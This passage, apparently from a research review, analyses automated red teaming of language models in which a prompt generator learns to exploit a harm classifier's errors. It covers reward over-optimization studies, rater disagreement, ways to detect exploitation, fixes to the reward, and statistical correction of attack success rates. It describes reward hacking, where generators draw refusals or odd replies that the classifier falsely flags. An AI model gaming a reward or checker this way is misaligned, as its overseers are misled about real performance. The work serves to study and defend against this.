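Measured success has risen from 30% to 78% while true success has fallen from 28% to 5%. This is *classifier exploitation*: the generator earns its reward from the classifier's errors instead of from harmful output. The classifier hasn't changed, but its overall J has dropped from 0.70 to 0.02 because it now mostly scores answers it gets wrong. Error rates measured before training therefore can't be used to correct the final 78%. Better attacks wouldn't have helped either, since a prompt that always produced truly harmful output would earn only 0.80, less than family C.

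The penalty determines how far this goes:

| β | Share of C | Measured success | True success | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 30% | 28% | 75% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 32% | 27% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 41% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 78% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

True success falls at every setting. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) explains why by proving that the change in true reward equals the covariance, over the starting distribution, between true reward and the factor by which training multiplies each item's probability. When the penalty is strong, the change is approximately the covariance between h and the classifier's reward, divided by β. Here that covariance is −0.004, so even slight training makes the prompts less harmful on average.

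A team could estimate the covariance before training by having raters label answers to a sample of prompts, but a positive value would be only weak reassurance. Suppose half of family A's prompts elicit harmful answers 10% of the time and the other half 50%, so the family's average is still 30%. The covariance becomes +0.023. As β decreases, measured success rises throughout. True success climbs from 28% to 33% at β = 0.3, as the generator learns to prefer the more effective half, but then drops to 14% at β = 0.1 and 0.2% at β = 0.05 as the generator shifts to family C.

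### Over-optimization without any disagreement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this rise and fall in experiments with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" models learned from these labels and then supplied the reward for training a language model. As training continued, the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed:

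gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found a similar curve for methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

The gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one, so its labels were perfectly consistent. Over-optimization happened anyway, because a proxy trained on such labels can still be wrong about text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error caused most of the fall in gold score. Under the simplest assumptions, noise independent of an answer's quality would only have made the true gains smaller than the proxy's scores indicated. If the noise varied as much as true quality did, half of the apparent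 gain would be real.

Their results also suggest that a drift penalty can help only to a limited extent. The gold score depended on how far the model had drifted, whatever the penalty, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on training settings. In the three-family example, too, changing β only selects a different point along one path, and no point on that path has a higher true success rate than the start.

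Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, removed disagreement even more completely by using arithmetic, where nobody disputes the answer. They added errors to a correct checker so that it also rewarded any output containing the word "Certainly" in one test, and any output containing "python" in another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, report that training with the original checker reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and collapsed to 0.6% with the "python" error.

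With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working, but with "python" it wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the rewarded pattern appeared at the start and on whether outputs containing it were better or worse than average. The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer led to fewer errors at the start but a worse result at the end of training.

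### Where rater disagreement enters

Rater disagreement is one reason f and s differ between kinds of text. In the earlier example of noisy labels, refusals that name a weapon scored 0.70. At β = 0.1, a prompt that draws such refusals gains a factor of about 70 over a prompt in family A. Harmful fiction that most raters excuse instead scores too low.

Classifiers make more errors on text that raters disagree about. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched 80% of them where the raters were unanimous and 58% where they were not. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reported a similarly steep drop for offensive language. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since a two-to-one vote might have gone the other way with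 different raters. The gap may also overstate the problem for red teaming, because in 43% of the disputed posts the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive, and many harm classifiers would flag both.

A reward also depends on how confident the classifier is when it is wrong. On errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive, the majority-trained classifier had an average confidence of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a version with a separate output for each rater. If these were mistaken reward scores, the lower confidence would shrink the generator's incentive by a factor of more than eight at β = 0.1. The version with separate outputs could therefore be the safer reward, even though it was slightly less accurate on disputed posts.

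Structured disagreement also makes it unclear what counts as an error. Suppose family C's answers are stories containing harmful stereotypes, which the reference standard permits. Under a standard that forbids them, the final generator's true success rate is 84% instead of 5%, and it has found the target's most serious weakness rather than exploited the classifier.

The classifier also makes errors unrelated to rater disagreement, because raters label a limited sample of text and it must extrapolate to everything else. Agreement among raters on that sample is not evidence about text they haven't read. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites one audit in which changing the style of answers affected how many harmful ones safety judges missed, and another that found judges much less reliable on unfamiliar and ambiguous text.

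### Which results carry over to red teaming

Gupta and Joshi conclude that reward errors do the most damage when the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or ruin it. This should hold for red teaming, because it follows from how reinforcement learning uses rewards. But most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Three of the assumptions behind the more reassuring results are also doubtful for a red-team generator.

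In experiments that flip the reward at random, the errors are different each time, so they average out. But a trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a prompt that leads to a mistaken flag will keep earning reward.

Persistent errors can still be fairly harmless when the model can't choose its tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, basing the reward on either the original tests (about three per task) or about a hundred newer ones. The original tests passed many wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new problems, the main model did only 0.2 points worse when trained with the original tests than with the stricter ones, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps. These models had to attempt every task, and the training algorithm compared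 only answers to the same task. A red-team generator writes its own prompts, so it can switch from family A to family C. Assigning each attack a goal, and comparing only attacks with the same goal, would block some of this switching, though the generator could still learn wording that triggers false positives. The assigned goals may be one reason Padmakumar and colleagues saw less reward hacking with varied goals and rubrics than with a single detector.

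The third difference is how much reward the model can get by doing the task properly. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a correct sum received full reward, so a model that could do arithmetic gained nothing extra from the trigger word. A red-team generator may find few real attacks against a well-defended target, and false positives can then be its best source of reward.

The generator has to come across family C before it can exploit it. With 256 prompts per training step, a family that makes up 1% of prompts appears two or three times in each step, while one that makes up one prompt in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps. The drift penalty also limits the growth of rare families. If C started at one prompt in 10,000, its share at the optimum would be 4% at β = 0.1 and 89% at β = 0.05.

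Lee and colleagues warn that weighting the toxicity score too heavily is likely to lead the generator to "spurious modes" of the classifier, meaning prompts that score well for the wrong reasons and have low probability under the starting model. The drift penalty discourages such prompts, but it does much less to discourage contested content, because the starting model already produces stories, jokes and refusals often.

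### Harms that earn no reward

The opposite error leads the generator to neglect real harm. Suppose half of a generator's prompts seek abuse and half seek dangerous financial advice, again with invented numbers:

| | Abuse | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| True harm, h | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity, s | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False positive rate, f | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Expected reward | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Share after training, β = 0.1 | 86% | 14% |

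The target is three times as likely to fail on financial advice, yet the generator largely stops producing prompts about it. Measured success rises from 18% to 25% while true success falls from 60% to 38%. Precision falls only from 90% to 88%, so a team that checked only flagged outputs would find most of them harmful and probably conclude that training had gone well. To see the problem, the team would also have to check outputs that the classifier passed.

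Financial advice is a realistic choice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* finds that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. Disagreement can produce the same blind spot when only a minority of raters recognise a kind of abuse and the majority label is "harmless".

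Missed successes are more serious in red teaming than research on reasoning models suggests. When Egashira and colleagues had their checker reject every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. It needed only one acceptable way to give each answer. A red team needs to find as many kinds of failure as it can, so finding another way to earn reward doesn't make up for the harm it has stopped testing. Egashira and colleagues also note that a model gets no useful signal in a domain where the checker rejects everything.

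Training the generator for variety, as Yun and colleagues do, solves only part of this problem. The classifier's score still determines which patterns are covered, so the generator will produce few prompts that elicit dangerous advice scored at 0.09. Training the target to resist the attacks that the generator found will then leave this weakness unchanged.

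## Detecting classifier exploitation during training

A rising reward looks the same whether it comes from harmful answers or from the classifier's mistakes. Telling the two causes apart requires scoring the answers in a different way. In the clearest published case, Lee and colleagues used a second classifier.

### A reward for refusals

Lee and colleagues normally used Llama Guard as the reward when attacking safety-trained models. In an appendix, they replaced it with a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier, which Hong and colleagues had also used, and trained a generator to attack Llama-2. The generator learned to write prompts that Llama-2 refused. Of the four example prompts in the appendix, three ask for help hurting invented groups of people and one asks for a video featuring extremists. Llama-2 declined all four in almost the same words, each time naming what it would not do. RoBERTa scored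 these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, and Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02.

The RoBERTa classifier took both the prompt and the answer as input, so a hostile prompt may have raised the score by itself. The refusals also repeated much of the hostile wording. The classifier was trained on hateful and ordinary posts, and its training data probably included few chatbot refusals, if any.

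This case shows exploitation, but it doesn't show that rater disagreement caused it. Few raters would call a polite refusal hate speech, so unfamiliar text is a more likely cause than contested labels. Four chosen examples also can't show how often the generator did this. Plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity-driven method exploited RoBERTa too, on both Llama-2 and Gemma, so the problem wasn't limited to one training method. When Llama Guard supplied the reward, the curiosity-driven method found no successful prompts against either model, so its apparent successes under RoBERTa may all have been false.

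The transfer test in the same paper revealed a different failure. It changed the target model but kept the same judge, Llama Guard. Plain reinforcement learning had produced nearly identical prompts, which failed on nine of the ten other models. They still succeeded 91% of the time on the tenth, so the generator may have found a single real weakness. Lee and colleagues' own method scored lower on the original target, Gemma-2b-it (85% against 98%), but its more varied prompts succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on the other ten models.

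Prompts that exploit the classifier could still pass a transfer test. For example, prompts that earn reward by drawing refusals would probably work on any model that refuses in similar words. A transfer test measures how widely a set of attacks applies but is weak evidence about whether the flagged answers are harmful.

### When several classifiers agree

Hong and colleagues checked for exploitation and concluded that their generator had not overfitted to its reward. On answers from Dolly, a model without Llama-2's safety tuning, the RoBERTa scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers. GPT-4 labelled 3,000 answers from each training method. Taking GPT-4's labels as correct, Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.81.

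The breakdown they print beside these figures is less reassuring:

| | RoBERTa: toxic | RoBERTa: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: toxic | 23.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4: not toxic | 20.9% | 52.0% |

RoBERTa flagged 44.5% of the answers as toxic, and both RoBERTa and GPT-4 flagged 23.6%. Precision for the "toxic" label is therefore 23.6 / 44.5, or 0.53. The reported 0.71 and 0.94 match the "not toxic" label (52.0 / 72.9 and 52.0 / 55.6). Kappa between the two models is about 0.48. GPT-4 judged nearly half of the answers that counted as successes to be not toxic, even though its instructions defined toxic text to include anything that might make someone uncomfortable. GPT-4 isn't a reference standard, and human raters might have agreed with RoBERTa on some of these answers, but the comparison doesn't support the claim that the two models judged alike.

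Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2, this time scoring its answers with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses. Nearly all the responses they print are polite explanations that a question made no sense, and several are about pets. One, which says that cats cannot be friends with humans, scored 0.99. Llama-2 had been instructed to explain when a question was incoherent, so odd questions reliably drew such replies. The classifier may have learned to flag any sentence that says a whole group cannot do something, even if the group is cats or dogs. This classifier's scores also had the 0.92 correlation with the reward.

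In a small pilot, 16 people made 100 attempts to get a toxic answer from Llama-2, and no attempt scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign of the strength of automated red teaming, but the participants were trying to elicit toxic text, while the generator needed only a high score.

Classifiers that learn from similar labels can agree and still be wrong. If two of them learned from online comments, where violent words often signal abuse, both may flag a refusal that repeats those words. In the earlier three-family example, a second classifier with the same errors on family C would have repeated the false flags there, so agreement could have stayed high while true success collapsed. A correlation over all answers can also hide errors among the flagged ones, because separating obviously mild text from obviously abusive text raises the correlation.

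*HarmBench* (2024) shows how hard it is to make a final judge fully separate from the classifier used during development. The benchmark has one classifier for developing attacks, which matches human labels 88.6% of the time, and another for final scoring, which matches them 93.2% of the time. Using different base models helps separate the two, but the development classifier was trained on half of the examples used to train the final one, so a systematic mistake in those labels could affect both.

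### A classifier built for the target model

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of classifier for getting GPT-3 to produce false statements. They trained the first kind on CREAK, a public dataset of true and false claims. They trained the second on 20,000 statements collected from GPT-3 itself, after two people had labeled each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither.

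| | CREAK | Built for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true statements | 78% | 90% |
| Accuracy on false statements | 75% | 44% |
| Accuracy on "neither" | no such label | 19% |
| Initial GPT-3 statements classed as false | 61% | 30% |
| Answers classed as false after training | 95% | 74% |

The generator trained with the CREAK reward elicited toxic text and descriptions of violence that made no claims that could be true or false. Casper and colleagues saw no tendency for the answers to be untrue. The generator trained with the tailored reward elicited text about American politics, much of it on subjects common in misinformation.

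The tailored classifiers seem to have provided the better reward, even though they caught fewer than half of the false statements in their own validation data and the two raters agreed on only 60.5% of the labels. Casper and colleagues credit the "neither" label, which gave the classifiers a category for text that makes no factual claim. Training on GPT-3's writing probably helped too. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the tailored option changed the text, the labels and the definition of falsehood at once.

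The success of the tailored reward is also less certain than the failure of CREAK. Casper and colleagues report no human ratings of the final answers, and many of their examples are garbled fragments. The generator produced political text although the training data contained almost none. They take this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised well, but a generator exploiting the classifiers' errors on unfamiliar text might have done the same.

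They also replaced the human labels with labels from ChatGPT. ChatGPT labelled as false only about a quarter of the statements that humans had, and classifiers trained on its labels were as easy to exploit as those trained on CREAK. This matters for current practice because many recent rewards come from language models.

### Recent checks

Recent projects check for classifier exploitation, but their checks vary in strength. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains a generator for multi-turn conversations. It calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge, uses GPT-4o as a separate judge, and reports substantial agreement between human ratings and the automated scores.

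Yun and colleagues repeated their training with a different safety classifier and again measured success rates above 80%. But the new classifier replaced the old one as both reward and judge, so the result shows that the method can satisfy either classifier. A generator that exploited each classifier in turn could also achieve this.

*REPRO* (2026), which refines attack prompts by an evolutionary search, reports a 100% success rate. Rescoring the attacks with the evaluation prompts of two standard benchmarks gave 100% again. But the rescoring covered only attacks that the original judge had accepted, so the search had already selected them for passing a language-model judge. *REPRO* acknowledges this and recommends that people and a judge not used in the search both label a stratified sample.

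### What to check at each checkpoint

Before training, a team can collect the target's ordinary refusals, its replies to nonsense questions and its harmless answers on sensitive subjects, then score them all with the proposed reward. If any group scores high, the generator is likely to learn to elicit replies of that kind. This check would probably have exposed the weakness in RoBERTa with very little work, though it can't reveal errors on kinds of text the team didn't think to include.

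During training, a separate judge can score every answer with little compute. It should be a different model trained on different labels, and the generator should never receive its scores. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024) uses a larger independent classifier for this reason, and scores answers with and without their prompts. If a score drops sharply without the prompt, it may have come mostly from the attacker's words. The score may also drop because the answer is harmful only in context, so a person should read a few of these answers.

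A gap between reward and judge scores that widens during training is a stronger sign of exploitation than a constant gap, which may only reflect different definitions of harm. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the gap with a separate test classifier and found that it was larger at higher levels of training success. Two training methods can therefore be compared fairly only at the same level of measured success.

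Human ratings are still necessary because the judge may share the reward's errors. For each *checkpoint*, or saved version of the generator, a team could randomly sample 100 flagged and 100 passed answers. Raters shouldn't know how an answer scored or which checkpoint it came from, and each batch should mix checkpoints so that a change in the raters' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the generator. Ten checkpoints with two raters per answer would take 4,000 ratings.

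Precision among the flagged answers is often the earliest warning sign. In the three-family example, it fell from 75% to 43% while true success fell only from 28% to 22%. With 100 ratings at each point, the drop in precision is about five times its standard error. The drop in true success, measured on 100 random answers, is about equal to its standard error, so it would be easy to miss.

The opposite problem, missed harm, appears in the answers that the classifier passes. In the earlier example of abuse and financial advice, 22% of the answers it passed after training were harmful.

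Rater agreement helps to explain a fall in precision. Since kappa depends on prevalence, a team should count how often raters split instead.

| Flagged answers | Other evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer are harmful | Raters agree that they are harmless | Plain classifier error, as with Llama-2's refusals |
| Fewer are harmful | Raters split more often | The generator has moved into contested content |
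| Most are harmful | Prompts are nearly identical | The generator has collapsed onto one weakness |
| Most are harmful | Many passed answers are harmful too | The reward misses some kinds of harm |

Yun and colleagues found that prompts could look diverse by the usual measure, the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, while concentrating on a few categories of harm. They therefore compared the categories that Llama Guard 2 assigned. This detects concentration within Llama Guard 2's list of harms, but not neglect of harms outside that list.

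Reading the fifty highest-scoring answers takes less than an hour and needs no statistics. The polite remarks about cats would have stood out at once. A team can't calculate the classifier's precision from these answers, though, because choosing the highest scores favors answers the classifier overrates.

Trying many times has a similar effect without any training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes "explicit" judge hacking, in which an attack uses the judge's score to improve itself, from "implicit" hacking, in which an attack makes so many attempts that some produce false positives. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, it has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers to the same request. A team that keeps only the highest-scoring of many answers should check the judge's accuracy on the answers it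 keeps.

### Changing the reward

The three-family example also allows a rough comparison of remedies. Family A contains most of the real attacks, while families B and C earn most or all of their reward from false positives. Each row below makes one change to training at β = 0.1. The added classifier catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones in every family, and its errors are independent of the original classifier's.

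| Change | Prompts in B | Prompts in C | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 28% |
| No change to the reward | 7% | 79% | 5% |
| Average score held at 0.5 | 15% | 32% | 17% |
| β raised to 0.2 | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| Classifier corrected on family C (5% false positives) | 34% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Average of two classifiers | 9% | 7% | 26% |
| Reward only when both classifiers flag | 3% | 0.2% | 29% |

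Requiring both classifiers to flag an answer works best here because they rarely make the same mistake. Averaging their scores still gives family C the highest reward, since a high score from one classifier can offset a low score from the other. Beutel and colleagues saw something similar when they averaged the Moderation API's score with an answer to a goal-specific question. Their generators' success rates were 79% to 89% as measured by the API, but only 3% to 15% as measured by the goal-specific questions. They concluded that the generator often optimised for the API score and largely ignored the other. They mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative, which would give no reward for satisfying only one.

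Requiring both classifiers to agree means missing more harmful outputs. In the example, it reduces sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.64, and the generator gets no reward for any harm that either classifier always misses. The requirement also fails if the classifiers make the same errors. Casper and colleagues used five classifiers trained on the same CREAK data, and the generator still exploited them.

Using a single stronger classifier is simpler. Lee and colleagues reduced classifier exploitation by switching to Llama Guard, but this required running a larger model on every answer. The curiosity-driven method never succeeded under Llama Guard, which suggests that a stricter reward can also leave the generator with little to learn from.

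Raising the drift penalty is easy because it changes only one number, but it holds back real attacks along with false ones. Hong and colleagues found that a larger penalty made prompts more varied but lowered measured success. Their setting of β = 0.001 was so weak that it could hardly have restrained a generator trained to the optimum.

Zhao and colleagues set a threshold for the classifier's score instead of maximising the score. Once the average score passes the threshold, their generator gains more from variety than from a higher score. They argue that the difference between scores of 0.83 and 0.96 means little, and that people might well consider the lower-scoring answer worse. Their method was less prone to over-optimisation than maximising the score. However, the threshold needs to be realistic. In the three-family example, even family A averages only 0.275, so the generator can reach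 a threshold of 0.5 only by exploiting errors.

Retraining the classifier on its mistakes addresses the cause more directly, but it needs new human labels and often several rounds. In the example, correcting family C shifts the generator to family B, and true success ends below where it started. Correcting both families would raise true success to 30%. *ARES* (2026) applies this method to a reward model used in safety training. It adds the failures found by red teaming to the model's original training data, which should reduce the risk that fixing new errors brings back old ones. The new examples may also be hard to label. When Vidgen and colleagues collected text that had fooled their classifier, rater agreement fell as the text became more realistic.

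Stopping early requires no change to the reward, but the team must know when to stop. Hong and colleagues set the length of training by when the first method had kept its average reward above 0.9 for ten rounds, which can allow exploitation to develop fully before training ends. Using human ratings to decide is better, but can be imprecise. In the version of the example where true success first rises from 28% to 33%, rating 200 random answers at each checkpoint would give that difference a standard error of nearly five points. The team could detect a collapse but would have trouble finding the peak. If true success falls from the start, as in the table, the best checkpoint is the untrained generator.

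A team can also predict how much raters will disagree and subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This requires several labels per training example and a model that predicts disagreement well. The penalty would have done little about Llama-2's refusals, because raters would have agreed that they were harmless. It can help with contested content, but it does so by steering the search away from that content. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 makes a prompt about seven times rarer at the optimum.

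A penalty based on rater disagreement could be a mistake. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about answers on suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and self-harm, so penalizing disagreement would discourage the generator from testing those subjects. If a team uses such a penalty anyway, it should reserve a fixed share of prompts for contested subjects and have people rate the answers. It could also train a separate generator for each standard, which costs more but keeps the generators searching for disputed harms.

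## Correcting the attack success rate

When training ends, the team still has to report how often its attacks succeed, and it usually takes that figure from a judge that makes mistakes. The formula for expected reward also gives the average measured rate, where θ is the share of outputs that are truly harmful, and s and f are the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate:

measured rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

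*Comparison requires valid measurement* applies this identity to two equally vulnerable systems. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the outputs from each, but on average it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Most of the judge's errors are missed successful attacks on the first system and false positives on the second.

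The measured rate equals the true rate only when θ = f / (f + 1 − s). For the judge in the earlier 100-output example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, this happens at a true rate of one third. The measured rate is too high below this rate and too low above it, so a true rate of 5% would appear as 13.5%, and a true rate of 90% as 73%. The measured gap between any two attacks is the true gap multiplied by J.

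Such distortions can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a study in which a rule-based judge counted 24% of attacks on Claude Haiku as successful and 40% of those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

### Counting any success in many tries

Many studies count an attack as successful if any of K answers to the same request is harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 answers to each request for its own method and kept the highest-scoring one, but sampled only one answer for the rival. Even a perfect judge would not make these figures comparable. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

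A judge's false flags add up in the same way, as in the earlier example of 100 harmless answers. If all 392 answers are harmless and the judge wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 1%, it will report a false success 98% of the time. The table gives the chance for other error rates and numbers of tries:

| False positive rate per answer | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries | 10,000 tries |
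|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |

A judge's errors are rarely independent. Answers to the same request resemble one another, so the judge tends to misclassify many of them or none, and its false successes affect fewer requests than the table suggests.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) drew 30,000 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 400 prompts. The HarmBench classifier flagged only 0.3% of the 12 million answers, but it flagged at least one for 398 of the prompts. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many of those 398 were real successes. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 95% of prompts.

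Sending the same request repeatedly is also a strong baseline. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one about how paid adult websites structure their subscriptions. Reports of a success rate therefore need to include the number of tries and the rate per answer.

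### Solving for the true rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the identity:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f) = (measured rate − f) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the 100-output example, the judge flagged 24%, and (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 gives the true rate, 20%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language-model judges.

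A team has to estimate s and f from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If the judge scores n outputs, and people have labelled n₁ harmful and n₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[ m(1 − m)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / J²

where m is the measured rate and θ the corrected one. Suppose the judge flags 24% of 10,000 outputs, and the team has labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The corrected rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 27%. If the team knew s and f exactly, the interval would run from 19% to 21%. Scoring another 10,000 outputs would therefore hardly help. Labelling 150 harmless outputs and 50 harmful ones would narrow the interval by about a tenth, because harmless outputs are more common and their errors matter more. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using the results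 to choose the split.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an estimate of HIV prevalence from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 208 of 221 people with HIV and negative for 31 of 32 people without it. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 people without HIV in the validation study. A red team with few labelled harmless outputs would get a similarly imprecise corrected attack success rate.

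Dividing by J magnifies errors. At a true rate of 20%, an error of one percentage point in f moves the corrected rate by 1.1 points if J is 0.7, and by 8 points if J is 0.1. If J is 0, the formula is undefined, and the judge's flags carry no information about the true rate.

The formula can also return impossible values. If the measured rate is below f, the corrected rate is negative, and if it is above s, the corrected rate exceeds 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a correction that estimated one of its two error rates from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores were above 100%, and for 28 of those the entire confidence interval was too. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so many, and more probably the error rates did not describe the judge's behaviour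 on the data. Lee, Zeng and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 100%, which can hide this problem, so a team should publish the uncut values as well.

Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data for each error rate. In their simulations, it covered the true value about 95% of the time. Another option is bootstrapping, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did by resampling whole scientific papers, because comparisons between reviews of the same paper are related. A red team should likewise resample whole prompts along with all their answers.

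### Old error rates on new attacks

The correction fails badly when the generator has learned to exploit the classifier. In the three-family example, where training shifted the generator towards prompts that draw harmless but flagged answers, the judge began with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10.1%. After training, it flagged 78% of answers. Applying the initial error rates gives:

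(0.781 − 0.101) / (0.800 − 0.101) = 0.97

The true rate is 5%, so the correction made the estimate worse. At the old false positive rate, false alarms could account for at most 10 of the 78 percentage points, and the formula counts the rest as real harm.

Estimating the judge's error rates on the final attacks would remove the bias. But the false positive rate on those attacks is 78% and J is 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in that rate would change the corrected success rate by 48 points. It would be better for the team to have people rate 200 random answers instead of using the judge, which would give an estimate of about 5%, plus or minus 3 points.

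Lee, Zeng and colleagues prove that their correction is valid even when the labelled data and the test data contain different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Training a generator violates that condition because it changes which harmless answers the judge evaluates.

Borrowing error rates from another target model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on exam questions, using a language model as the judge. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of error rates could not fit both. In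 mathematics, the difference in J was not significant and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++. It starts from the average of the human labels for the model being evaluated, then adjusts that average using the judge's scores, giving them less weight as J falls. On the biology questions, it correctly found that Gemma was ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that just missed the true value of 4.8.

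Direct human rating can work better than a corrected judge even when nothing is exploiting the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Correcting a judge's scores never gave a more precise estimate than estimating directly from the same number of human labels. A correction is most useful when the judge is accurate or when existing labels clearly apply to the new outputs.

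### A human audit of flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audits how judges perform on real attacks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and through four attack methods. They screened the outputs with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, and people then labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5. The labels ranged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs and hired raters labelled the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

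The audit's counts show that 1,437 of the labelled outputs, or 22%, were harmful. Its text swaps the harmful and harmless percentages and gives 78% as the harmful share. The counts mean that nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms.

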